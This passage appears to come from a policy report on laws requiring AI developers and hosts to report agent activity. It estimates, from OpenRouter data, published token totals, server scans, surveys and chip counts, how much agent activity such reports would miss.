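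The remedy is to apply the reporting duty wherever the model runs, so that the wholesaler can't avoid reporting its agent by moving the model. Exempting private individuals creates less incentive to avoid the duty, because a business can't easily pass off paying its suppliers as a hobby. It could still conceal its agent, but that would break the law.

### Surveys instead of reports

Surveys can still provide some information about private use without a reporting duty. They are the alternative that best fits this position, because people can decline to answer and nobody has to install anything. Tanjaya and Pratt list surveys among the ways to learn how people use a model, and recommend that open-model developers work out better methods with academics and civil society groups. They also point to the U.S. Crash Report Sampling System, which helps weigh the costs and benefits of road safety rules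 by sampling crashes from police reports, without requiring drivers to report every trip.

Suppose a statistical office surveyed 2,000 randomly chosen adults, and 60 of them, or 3 percent, ran an agent on their own hardware. If everyone answered accurately, the 95 percent confidence interval for all adults would be about 2.3 to 3.7 percent, which is precise enough to show whether private use is rare. The survey's estimate of autonomy would be much less precise. If half of those 60 people approved every action their agent took, the interval for the share of all such users who do so would be about 37 to 63 percent.

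Volunteers could provide some of the detail by sharing logs, as ChatGPT users did when they agreed to share their conversations for the WildChat dataset. Logs from self-hosted agents could show how long sessions last and how often the agent asks for permission, which people are unlikely to remember accurately. But volunteers may differ from other users, so researchers would need the random survey to judge how much.

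Neither method measures total activity well if a few people account for most of it. If one adult in 10,000 ran thousands of agents, a survey of 2,000 adults would have about an 18 percent chance of including any of those people. Surveys would also miss people who use agents for fraud and lie about it, although those people wouldn't file honest reports under a legal duty either.

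## How much agent activity runs outside the largest developers' models

No developer can tell from its own records what fraction *v* of all tool calls it sees, but outsiders can try to estimate *v* by adding up the traffic on each route that agents use to reach their models.

### Coverage as a sum over routes

Let *s* be a route's share of all agent activity, and let *f* be the fraction of the activity on that route that the reporting parties see. Coverage, *C*, is the sum over all routes:

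*C* = *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*f*ₙ

The unobserved share is 1 − *C*. If two reporting parties see the same request, *f* counts it once.

The table applies the formula to an invented country. Under the first law, only the four largest developers report, and under the second, cloud platforms and hosts also report.

| Route | Share of tool calls (*s*) | Seen by the four developers (*f*) | Adds to coverage, first law | Adds to coverage, second law |
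|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four developers' own services | 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| The same models, bought through clouds | 20% | 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| Other developers' models, rented from hosts | 20% | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Self-hosted models | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Coverage | | | 60% | 90% |

The four developers' models make 70 percent of the tool calls in this country, but the developers see only 60 percent, because some cloud platforms don't pass on the content. A developer's coverage therefore can't exceed its market share. Nearly all the published evidence concerns *s*, so it can show the most that a duty on the largest developers could cover, but not how much it would cover.

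### What passes through OpenRouter

The best public evidence on *s* comes from OpenRouter, which handles requests for more than 400 open-weight and closed models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models handled about a third of its tokens by late 2025. Two later studies by economists with licensed access to the data extend the series. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) supplies the rows for January 2024 and April 2026 below. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) supplies the last row, from a sample of about 0.1 percent of requests.

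| Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Of requests | Of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 1 January 2024 | 84.4% | 90.6% | 48.1% |
| Late 2025 | about a third | – | – |
| Week of 13 April 2026 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 15.3% |
| 14 June to 11 October 2026 | 69.4% | – | 24.5% |

The first row warrants caution because OpenRouter handled only 11.4 billion tokens that week and its early users mostly wanted open-weight models. As the service grew, the open-weight share fell by more than half and then doubled. Aubakirova and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the balance had settled at roughly 30 percent open-weight, but it stayed there for a few months at most.

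The open-weight share differs from the share outside the largest developers, because small companies also sell closed models and large ones also publish open weights. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated the share of OpenRouter's tokens that went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The remaining share includes these four companies' open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

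| Week beginning | Four laboratories' share | All tokens (trillions) | Four laboratories' closed models (trillions) | Everything else (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 64% | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 62% | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 23% | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 |

The four laboratories' share fell even though their traffic grew nearly fortyfold in 18 months, because all other traffic grew more than two-hundredfold. Most of the drop in share came in the last six months, when the laboratories' traffic almost tripled and the rest grew about sixteenfold.

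If a law had required the four laboratories to report their OpenRouter traffic from January 2026, their reports would have covered at most 62 percent of tokens at the start and at most 23 percent by late July, with no change in the law or in anyone's compliance. The reports would have shown only growth in the laboratories' own traffic. A regulator could not have inferred the remaining traffic from that growth, because agent use of open-weight and closed models rises and falls almost independently from week to week.

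Most of the other 77 percent ran on open-weight models. Closed models from all developers had 27.1 percent of tokens in the summer sample, only a little more than the four laboratories had in that July week. Many of the open-weight models were Chinese. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), a Korean-language article from the Chinese state news agency, reports that by 26 July Chinese models had drawn more OpenRouter tokens than American ones for 13 weeks in a row, and that the five most used models were all Chinese. The four laboratories may therefore not be the largest developers, at least on this router.

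A law that named particular models would go out of date even faster than one that named developers. In the spring of 2026, on average, 35 percent of the ten models most used on OpenRouter, measured by tokens, were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 85 percent of the top ten developers.

### Why the units disagree

In the April week, open-weight models accounted for nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens but less than a sixth of the spending, because the average token from a closed model cost about five times as much as one from an open-weight model. In the summer sample, it cost about eight times as much.

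Requests and tokens also differ because an agent usually sends its model the whole history of the task with every new request. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 10 steps sends 1,000 tokens in the first request and 10,000 in the last, for a total of 55,000. An agent that takes 20 steps sends 210,000, nearly four times as many tokens for twice as many steps. In OpenRouter's summer sample, requests for agent tasks such as running a workflow averaged about 48,000 tokens, and coding requests about 61,000. Agent tasks made up 13.7 percent of requests but 33.3 percent of tokens.

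Spending rises more slowly than tokens in these long sessions because hosts can store text they have already processed and charge less to reuse it. By April 2026, stored text made up between 40% and 50% of OpenRouter's tokens.

Some models are also wordier than others. Taboga reports that Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced about 130 million tokens of output on a standard set of tests, compared with a median of about 63 million. If a firm split its tasks evenly between Kimi K3 and a typical model, Kimi K3 would account for about two thirds of the output tokens.

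In the wholesaler's session, the share of activity that the closed model's developer misses depends heavily on what is counted. The developer misses 80 percent of the requests and two thirds of the tool calls. Suppose the 10 planning requests sent to the closed model average 30,000 tokens, the 40 subtasks sent to the open-weight model average 5,000, and the wholesaler rents the open-weight model at a fifth of the closed model's price per token. The developer would then miss only 40 percent of the tokens and about 12 percent of the spending.

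A developer that wanted to look well informed would choose the last figure, and a critic would choose the first. Spending is a poor guide to what agents do, because a wrong payment is just as large when a cheap model orders it. Tool calls come closest to measuring actions, and sessions come closest to measuring tasks, but most published series are in tokens, so the estimates have to use token counts.

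### The open-weight share of agentic tokens

So far the figures have covered all use, including chatbots and translation. Agentic tokens are a narrower measure, and their share has changed enormously.

| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 21.42 | 1.82 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.01 | 5.60 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.23 | 49.19 | 53.9% |
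| July 2026 | 248.40 | 167.21 | 67.3% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.26 | 371.10 | 76.8% |

These monthly totals come from the labour-market study by Borri and colleagues. Agentic tokens grew about two-hundredfold in a year, while all other tokens grew less than sixfold. The rise began after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, and the agentic share increased every month after that. Part of the growth probably reflects longer sessions, in which each tool call carries more history, so tool calls may have grown less than two-hundredfold.

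The relevant figure for a reporting law is the open-weight share of these agentic tokens. The closest published figure seems to be in the same study, which used labels that OpenRouter's software assigned to a sample of requests. The table gives the split for a few of these labels.

| Type of task | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, all | 72.2% | 25.1% |
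| Coding, all | 70.0% | 28.3% |
| Security audits | 87.3% | 56.8% |
| Finance and trading | 75.8% | 30.4% |
| Customer support | 43.3% | 20.2% |
| All tasks | 69.4% | 24.5% |

Agent tasks thus leaned slightly more towards open-weight models than other tasks did. But tasks were labelled by what the request was for, while a request counted as agentic if the response ended in a tool call. Coding requests therefore often counted as agentic, and some requests labelled as agent tasks may not have. Agent tasks made up only a third of the sampled tokens, when agentic tokens were nearly three quarters of the total.

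A cruder but safer estimate from the totals puts open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's agentic tokens between 58 and 96 percent. From July to September 2026, 72.6 percent of OpenRouter's tokens were agentic, and open-weight models had 69.4 percent of all tokens in the sample. The low figure assumes that all the non-agentic tokens, 27.4 percent of the total, came from open-weight models, so that only the remaining 42.0 percentage points of open-weight tokens were agentic. The high figure assumes that every open-weight token was agentic.

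The calculation assumes that the sample is representative and that its slightly longer period doesn't matter much. If both assumptions hold, open-weight models handled most of the agentic tokens on OpenRouter last summer, however the labels are interpreted. A reporting duty on the developers of closed models would have missed at least 58 percent of those tokens, except any that reached an open-weight model through a service run by one of those developers.

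### How little one router settles

OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's tokens, by the estimate in both economists' studies. Suppose that 77 percent of its tokens lie outside the four laboratories' closed models, and that nobody knows anything about the other 98 percent of the world's tokens. If *x* is the outside share of those other tokens, the outside share of all tokens is:

0.02 × 0.77 + 0.98*x*

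Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 1.5 and 99.5 percent. Even if OpenRouter handled 10 percent of the world's tokens, the range would still run from 7.7 to 97.7 percent.

The four laboratories probably have a larger share of usage elsewhere than on OpenRouter, so there is good reason to doubt that *x* is also 0.77. Routers attract people who want to switch between models, and 70 percent of OpenRouter's accounts have used models from at least two providers. A firm that wants only Claude or GPT can buy it from the developer or its usual cloud platform, and its usage then doesn't appear in these figures. Borri and colleagues, in the stock-return study, also think that developers and other sophisticated users are probably overrepresented on OpenRouter.

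OpenRouter's data are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out the use of open-weight models that firms can rent directly from a host or run themselves. It's hard to say how much of the first bias this cancels.

A small number of customers may also have a large influence on the shares. Up to April 2026, the average account had used 55 times as many tokens as the median account, even after the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme accounts. Only 35.8 percent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month, but a big customer that switches can move all its traffic at once. Taboga writes that Lindy, a start-up, reportedly did this when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A few such switches by heavy users could explain a good part of a drop like the one between January and July.

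The 2 percent is an estimate. The stock-return study compared OpenRouter's traffic in May 2026, about 100 trillion tokens a month, with a world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). It estimated that total from a published Google figure, allowing for the other large providers. The labour-market study still used 2 percent in November. By then OpenRouter's monthly traffic had quadrupled, so the figure could be right only if the rest of the world's traffic had quadrupled too.

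### Narrowing the range with published totals

Google's figure is the firmest of the published totals. At its developer conference in May 2026, the company said it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. If the world total was 7 quadrillion and all of Google's tokens went to its own closed models, at most 3.8 quadrillion, or 54 percent, lay outside the four laboratories, which is far below 99.5 percent.

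Chinese totals are inconsistent with this calculation. *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March, or about 4.2 quadrillion a month. Adding Google's 3.2 quadrillion gives 7.4 quadrillion, which exceeds the supposed world total even without counting the use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies outside China.

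Later figures are much higher. According to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), China's daily usage had passed 500 trillion tokens by June, or about 15 quadrillion a month. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) gives a forecast of 100 quadrillion for the whole year, an average of about 8.3 quadrillion a month.

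These numbers don't fit together well. If China had stayed at 500 trillion tokens a day from July to December, it would have used 92 quadrillion. Even at March's rate, April to June would add almost 13 quadrillion, which takes the total past 100 quadrillion without counting January to March. In August, Xinhua still gave "more than 140 trillion" as the current daily figure. Perhaps the totals count different things, or the forecast was out of date when CGTN reported it.

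With some assumptions, the totals can still be combined:

1. The estimate of 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month describes the world outside China.
2. All of Google's 3.2 quadrillion went to its own closed models, and none of it was used in China.
3. Nobody in China uses the four laboratories' closed models.
4. Everyone counts tokens in the same way.
5. Figures from different months of 2026 can stand side by side.

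Except in the first row, the low end of each range below assumes that the four laboratories handled all traffic outside China. The first row's low end counts only the outside traffic known from OpenRouter. The high end assumes that Google was the only one of the four with any traffic, which is unrealistic but keeps the high end from being too low. Both ends use the larger total of 7 quadrillion because it gives the wider range.

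| Chinese use included | Tokens a month in China (quadrillions) | Share of tokens outside the four laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% to 54% |
| At the March rate | 4.2 | 38% to 71% |
| At the average rate in the forecast for 2026 | 8.3 | 54% to 79% |
| At the June rate | 15 | 68% to 85% |

The four laboratories may handle nearly all tokens outside China, or less than half. With China included at the June rate, they handle less than a third. A regulator in Washington or Brussels will mostly care about the first row, because it is responsible for agents that act in its own jurisdiction. Anyone describing agents worldwide needs one of the other rows.

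The third assumption is probably close enough to true. According to Taboga, Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts for some 16 million exchanges with Claude, so some Chinese use reaches American models. But even if each exchange had used 100,000 tokens, the total would be 1.6 trillion, or about 0.3 percent of one day's use in China at the June rate.

The fourth assumption is much less certain, because some totals may include stored text that a model reads again and others may leave it out. On OpenRouter, leaving it out could nearly halve the count. If doing so cut the June figure for China from 15 to 7.5 quadrillion tokens and the other figures stayed the same, the last range would become 52 to 78 percent. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same page can produce different counts.

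The first assumption matters most for Western regulators, and it rests on a rough allowance for companies that have published less than Google. Monthly totals from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would help a great deal. If the three reported a combined 2 quadrillion tokens, the four laboratories' total would be 5.2 quadrillion, and at most 26 percent of a 7-quadrillion total could lie outside them. Totals from cloud platforms would be useful if they separated the four laboratories' closed models from everything else the platforms host. A single figure for all of Amazon's AI traffic wouldn't show how many of the tokens came from those closed models.

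None of these totals separates agents from chatbots. Google's presumably includes much text from its own consumer products, and the Chinese figures cover all kinds of use. At the low end of the last row, the totals are 15 quadrillion tokens in China and 7 quadrillion at the four laboratories. If 80 percent of the laboratories' tokens were agentic but only 20 percent of China's, the outside share of agentic tokens would be 35 percent. With the two percentages swapped, it would be 90 percent. The real percentages are unknown, so a range for all tokens may not hold for agents.

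### Outside the four laboratories, but not out of sight

The 77 percent is still visible to OpenRouter and the hosts. OpenRouter handled all of those 44.81 trillion tokens, which is how Taboga could count them, and a host handled each one too. For this traffic, a reporting duty on the four laboratories would cover at most 23 percent of tokens, while a duty on either the router or all of its hosts would cover 100 percent.

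Developers outside the four also see some of the use of their own models, even when the weights are public. Moonshot AI sells access to Kimi K3 through its own service, and paused new subscriptions soon after the release because demand exceeded its capacity. It could report on those customers as easily as Anthropic can report on its own customers, but it would know nothing about customers who used another host.

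The same is true of much of the Chinese total. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent both train models and run the data centres that serve them, so they presumably see a large part of the traffic. The published national total suggests that companies there already share their counts, or at least that somebody has enough of them to make an estimate. Jurisdiction might make it difficult for a European authority to get the same figures, but an agreement between governments could in principle solve that.

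In the formula, extending the duty to more companies raises *f* on more routes without changing any *s*. It can raise *f* to 1 for requests that pass through a router, a host or a developer's own service. For a model on the user's own hardware, *f* stays at 0 unless the user reports. OpenRouter's shares exclude that route, so they can't be used to estimate its *s*.

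## How much agent activity runs on privately operated hardware

The open-weight model in the wholesaler's office handles 40 subtasks each morning. No outside company logs them because, as Canale and Soulis point out, a local runtime creates no external traffic. Researchers therefore have to infer this route's share of activity, *s*, from model downloads, internet scans for model servers, surveys, or the amount of privately owned hardware.

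Most of this evidence concerns models, and a model on its own isn't an agent. Someone may use a local model only to translate letters. An agent on the same laptop may send its requests to Claude, which runs elsewhere, so that agent doesn't belong in this count. To count self-hosted agents, someone would have to observe both the software that runs the agent loop and where the model runs.

### Downloads

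*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Models from American, Chinese and European developers had 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. The total for all tracked models was over 3 billion. A sixfold increase probably reflects more use of open-weight models, but not necessarily on private hardware, because commercial hosts can download them too.

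Any request for a model's files counts as a download. An automated software test that fetches a fresh copy every night would add 365 downloads a year, even if nobody used the model for anything else. Lambert and Brand think this inflates the counts especially for small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 percent of downloads. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined.

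Download counts can also understate use, because one download can serve many machines and people get models from other sources, such as ModelScope and Ollama's library. Lambert and Brand consider the trends and the relative positions of models more reliable than the totals.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download records with duplicates removed, which are more precise than the public counts. But even a perfect count of downloads would not show what happens after the file arrives.

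Downloads of a local runtime such as Ollama or LM Studio would be slightly better evidence, since people who install one presumably mean to run a model themselves. But some installations may never be used, and Ollama can also send requests to the company's cloud.

### Scans for exposed servers

Ollama has no built-in authentication, so anyone can list the models on an Ollama server that is open to the internet. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this to count such servers. They tried Ollama's usual port on every public address in IPv4, the older and still widely used internet address system, every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, apart from three days of failures.

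The number of servers that answered rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last. Over the year, 152,137 addresses answered at least once, but 26.4 percent appeared on only one day. The yearly figure probably overstates the number of machines, because one machine can have several addresses over time.

The daily figure severely undercounts Ollama installations. A standard installation accepts connections only from its own machine, so the scan finds only installations whose owners changed that setting or used a common installation recipe that opens the port, and only if no firewall blocks the connection. It also misses servers on other ports and those with IPv6 addresses. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of installations that are exposed. The 16,059 servers would imply about 1.6 million installations if one in 100 were exposed, or about 160 million if one in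 10,000 were.

*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports a scan that confirmed one exposed Ollama server among devices at the edge of IPv6 networks, but warns against concluding that exposure is negligible across IPv6.

Many of the servers that Xu and colleagues found are hosted by cloud companies rather than kept in homes or offices. Of the addresses whose registered names gave a clue to the owner, 57 percent belonged to cloud and hosting companies and about 15 percent to residential internet providers. A firm that runs its own model on a machine rented from a cloud or hosting company is still self-hosting.

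It is much less clear how many of these servers handle requests from agents. The most common model, SmolLM2, has only 135 million parameters, probably too few for most agent tasks. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, with a persistent core of about 23,000. Just over 48 percent of hosts advertised support for tool calling. If that proportion held on Xu and colleagues' last day, about 7,700 exposed servers could have served an agent. However, a host can advertise tool calling without ever receiving a request that uses it.

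Exposed servers also make a reporting duty harder to apply. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can run their own work on these machines for free. The hardware's owner would then not know what the agent was for, and the attacker would be unlikely to report it.

Researchers can also scan for agent software. OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on the user's own device. *ASTELD* (2026) cites live checks from late March 2026 that found roughly 500,000 internet-facing instances. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites earlier scans that found just over 900 OpenClaw gateways exposed without authentication. The two figures count different things at different times, so they don't contradict each other, but quoting either as "the number of exposed agents" would be misleading.

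Unlike Ollama scans, OpenClaw scans find agents but don't show where the models run. An OpenClaw user can connect the agent to a closed model whose developer handles every request. Adding the two counts would therefore not give the number of self-hosted agents.

### Surveys and case studies

Surveys could measure self-hosting directly, but no official survey appears to have published the share of firms that run agents on models they host themselves. Most available figures come from companies that study software developers or sell to them.

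SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 percent of developers who add AI features to their applications use open models and 71 percent use closed ones. Only 51 percent of those using open models run them in production, compared with 63 percent of those using closed models, so about 40 percent of all these developers have an open model in production and about 45 percent have a closed one. SlashData's survey for the first quarter of 2026 covered more than 11,500 people in 95 countries, but these percentages may come from a different edition.

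The 40 percent figure overstates self-hosting, because developers can pay a host to run open models for them. It also covers more than agents, since an AI feature may be a chatbot or a search box, and it counts every developer equally, regardless of how many requests they send.

Survey results depend heavily on whom the survey reaches. In Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today*, 37.0 percent of respondents who used Temporal's software also used open-source models, compared with 12.4 percent of other respondents. A survey that recruited mainly through Temporal's customer list would have produced a figure about three times as high as the one for other engineers.

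Case studies at least show that self-hosted agents do real work:

- *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had open-weight models on local machines write data preparation scripts for long-running population studies. The models reproduced the researchers' own scripts with reasonable fidelity, and no sensitive data left the site.
- *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, which the firm's coding agent already used, with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on internal hardware.
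- *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) describes Grayhat Developers, a small software company that tried to replace its commercial coding agents with local models. The local models were too slow and not good enough, so the company kept the commercial agents for complex tasks and gave simpler ones to local models.

Grayhat estimates that local models could take over about 90 percent of its coordination work, such as finding internal information and updating project tools. This would cut its use of commercial AI by 27 to 36 percent. The developer would then have records of Grayhat's complex tasks but not its simple ones, as with the wholesaler. But a firm that writes a paper about self-hosting is unlikely to be typical, and three such cases are not enough to establish a national share.

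### Open-weight models in scientific papers

Scientific papers provide a much larger set of records, because authors usually name the models they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched about 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model. Among the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 44.0 percent used an open-weight family. Among papers that used several families, often to compare them, 87.2 percent included at least one open-weight family.

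The single-family figure varies with geography. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates open-weight use at about 52 percent for papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation and about 28 percent for those with no visible link to China. A European or American regulator who used the 44 percent figure would therefore probably overestimate local open-weight use, even in science.

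These papers are good evidence that open-weight models are common research instruments, but they don't measure agent activity. Dunivin studied models as instruments and objects of research, and so used software to remove statements that authors had used AI for drafting, literature searches or writing code. Those tasks are much closer to what agents do in an office. The study also gives a paper the same weight whether its researchers asked a model ten questions or ran it for a month. And a researcher who used Qwen may have rented it from a host, which would have seen every request.

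### What the stock of chips allows

Chips offer a different approach, since private hardware can't produce more tokens than it has time to compute. If *N* is the number of private accelerators (chips suited to running models, such as graphics cards), *r* is the number of output tokens each produces per second, and *h* is its hours of use per day, daily output is:

*N* × *r* × *h* × 3,600

For homes, Wccftech's *Sluggish PC Segment Sees Discrete GPUs Decline By 0.6%* cites a Jon Peddie Research forecast that the number of graphics cards in use will reach 183 million by 2029. The calculation below uses that figure for the present.

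Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips, about 40 percent of world capacity. Together, these figures imply a world total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on an older Nvidia data-centre chip), of which about 5.8 million, or 29 percent, are outside the five companies. Much of that belongs to smaller cloud companies and AI developers, so only part of it can count as self-hosting.

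According to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), an Apple M4 Max laptop chip running a compressed model with 70 billion parameters produces 10 or 11 tokens a second for one user, and an H100 produces about 90. The speed depends on how fast the chip reads memory, because it has to read nearly the whole model to produce each token. The model takes up 38 gigabytes, and the M4 Max reads 400 gigabytes a second.

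| Input | Home graphics cards | Company accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 183 million (forecast, assumed to hold now) | 5.8 million H100-equivalents (derived from Epoch AI) |
| Fraction that runs the owner's language models | 5% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) |
| Number in use, *N* | 9.15 million | 580,000 |
| Output tokens per second, *r* | 10 (assumed from the laptop figure) | 90 (assumed from the H100 figure) |
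| Hours of use per day, *h* | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| Output tokens per day | 0.33 trillion | 0.19 trillion |

For comparison, Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. That is about 5 billion a second, or 432 trillion a day, including both input and output. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, a ratio Epoch AI uses for general requests, the providers' output is about 48 trillion tokens a day. The next table changes only the hours of use.

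| Hours of use per day (assumed) | Private output per day (trillion tokens) | As a percentage of providers' output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 5.2 | 11% |

The estimate of agent activity on privately operated hardware rises in proportion to how much of the time that hardware is in use, which nobody has measured. A hobbyist's graphics card might run a model for six minutes a day, while a firm's server might run one all night.

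The assumed speed matters as much. The H100 speed assumes one request at a time, but a busy server can read the model from memory once and generate tokens for many requests at once. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 new Nvidia chips running a very large open-weight model can produce about 400,000 output tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip. At one hour of use a day, increasing the speed of the company accelerators in the example from 90 to 2,250 tokens a second would raise private output from 1.1 percent to about 10 percent of the providers' output.

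The world total is also uncertain. The estimate of 432 trillion tokens a day is lower than the 500 trillion reported for China alone in June. If providers' traffic came mostly from coding agents that read 25 tokens for every one they write, providers' output would be about 17 trillion tokens a day, and the private share would rise from 1.1 to 3.1 percent. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a range of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day for 2025. Using that range would make the private share look far larger, but only because the figures are out of date.

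The chip stock is also changing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and capacity for running agents 4.6-fold. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the number of tokens processed was growing around tenfold a year. If private hardware only kept pace with the rest, private output might be a smaller fraction of the total now than the end-of-2025 stock suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* is a warning against assuming that every chip the leading laboratories don't use is running someone's private model.

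Models can also run on hardware other than accelerators. Peddie, in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, expects PCs to contain 3 billion graphics processors of all kinds by 2029, most of them far weaker than a separate graphics card. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on each of two ordinary PCs without using a graphics card. They produced 2.36 and 0.62 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 7 minutes on one and 27 minutes on the other. That is too slow for conversation but tolerable for an agent that sorts documents overnight.

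The number of chips sets only a loose upper limit on how much agent activity could run on private hardware. If all 183 million graphics cards ran continuously at 10 tokens a second, they would produce about 158 trillion output tokens a day, more than three times the providers' output. People's habits and electricity bills will keep actual use below that level, but a count of chips can't measure their effect.

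### The range that remains

No sound estimate of self-hosted agent activity exists. Some does occur, since the case studies describe agents running on local models. If hardware were the only limit, well over half of agent activity could be self-hosted. The worked example puts the output of privately run models at 0.1 to 11 percent of providers' output, but that range follows from its assumptions and isn't a confidence interval. Agents could account for nearly all of the private output or almost none of it.

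Privately operated hardware still seems more likely to run a small share of agent activity than a large one. Hosts keep their chips busier than most private owners can, and Grayhat used commercial services for its hardest tasks even though it had strong reasons to want local models to succeed. The share could grow, since Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier, at least on benchmarks.

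Local models could also account for a small share of tokens but a larger share of actions. If firms keep short, simple tasks on these models, as the wholesaler does, the models will use fewer tokens for each tool call.

The example used for the coverage formula was an invented country that made 10 percent of its tool calls on self-hosted models. No published evidence shows whether that figure is too high or too low for a real country. If every developer, cloud platform and host reported perfectly, their reports would cover 99 percent of tool calls in a country where the self-hosted share was 1 percent and 70 percent in one where it was 30 percent, but the reports could look the same in both.

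## Whether visible agents can stand in for the unobserved ones

Suppose the parties that have to report can see 70 percent of all agent activity, and 10 percent of what they see runs without human involvement. If the rate in the hidden 30 percent is 40 percent, the true figure is 19 percent:

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

A regulator who took the 10 percent at face value would miss almost half of the unsupervised activity. Let *v* be the visible fraction, *p* the rate within it and *q* the rate in the hidden part. The error is then:

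true rate − *p* = (1 − *v*)(*q* − *p*)

If hidden agents behave like visible ones, *q* equals *p* and the error is zero, however many agents are hidden.

| Visible share (*v*) | Visible rate (*p*) | Hidden rate (*q*) | True rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 19% | 9 points |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 14% | 4 points |
| 30% | 10% | 12% | 11.4% | 1.4 points |

The 5 percent gap in the second row causes nearly three times the error of the 70 percent gap in the third.

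Estimates of rare events are even more sensitive to hidden activity. If 1 in 10,000 visible tool calls does serious harm, 10 in 10,000 hidden ones do, and a tenth of all calls are hidden, then more than half of the harmful calls would be hidden.

Nobody has measured *q*. Most of the available evidence compares open-weight models with closed ones, and much of it comes from OpenRouter, which handles requests to both. This evidence is directly relevant to what a duty on closed-model developers would miss, but it can only suggest what agents do on private hardware.

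### Growth and task mix on OpenRouter

In their labour-market study, Borri and colleagues calculated the weekly growth of agentic tokens separately for open-weight and closed models. They left out models they couldn't classify, which accounted for 6 percent of agentic tokens. The two growth rates had a correlation of only 0.04, so growth in one accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in the other.

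This is good evidence against using visible agents to estimate hidden growth from week to week, but much weaker evidence that visible and hidden agents differ in kind. Rising demand for agents raises both series, while customers who switch from one kind of model to the other raise one and lower the other, and the two effects could cancel out. Both series could also grow enormously over a year even if their weekly movements were unrelated.

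The study's main results also suggest that open-weight and closed-model agents differ. The economists measured how closely each listed US company's share price had followed the growth of agentic tokens up to September 2025, then tracked its job advertisements. Companies whose shares followed closed-model agents one standard deviation more closely had about 4.7 percent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. The effect for open-weight agents was indistinguishable from zero. Investors may have expected closed-model agents to do more of the work that companies hire people for. But agentic tokens were less than a tenth of OpenRouter's traffic at the time, so the result may not hold for the far larger open-weight use of 2026.

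The kinds of work look more alike. The table shows how each kind of model's tokens divide among tasks, calculated from the study's labels for requests from summer 2026.

| Type of task | Share of open-weight tokens | Share of closed-model tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 34.6% | 29.5% |
| Coding | 33.5% | 32.1% |
| Data extraction and transformation | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| Everything else | 26.2% | 30.0% |

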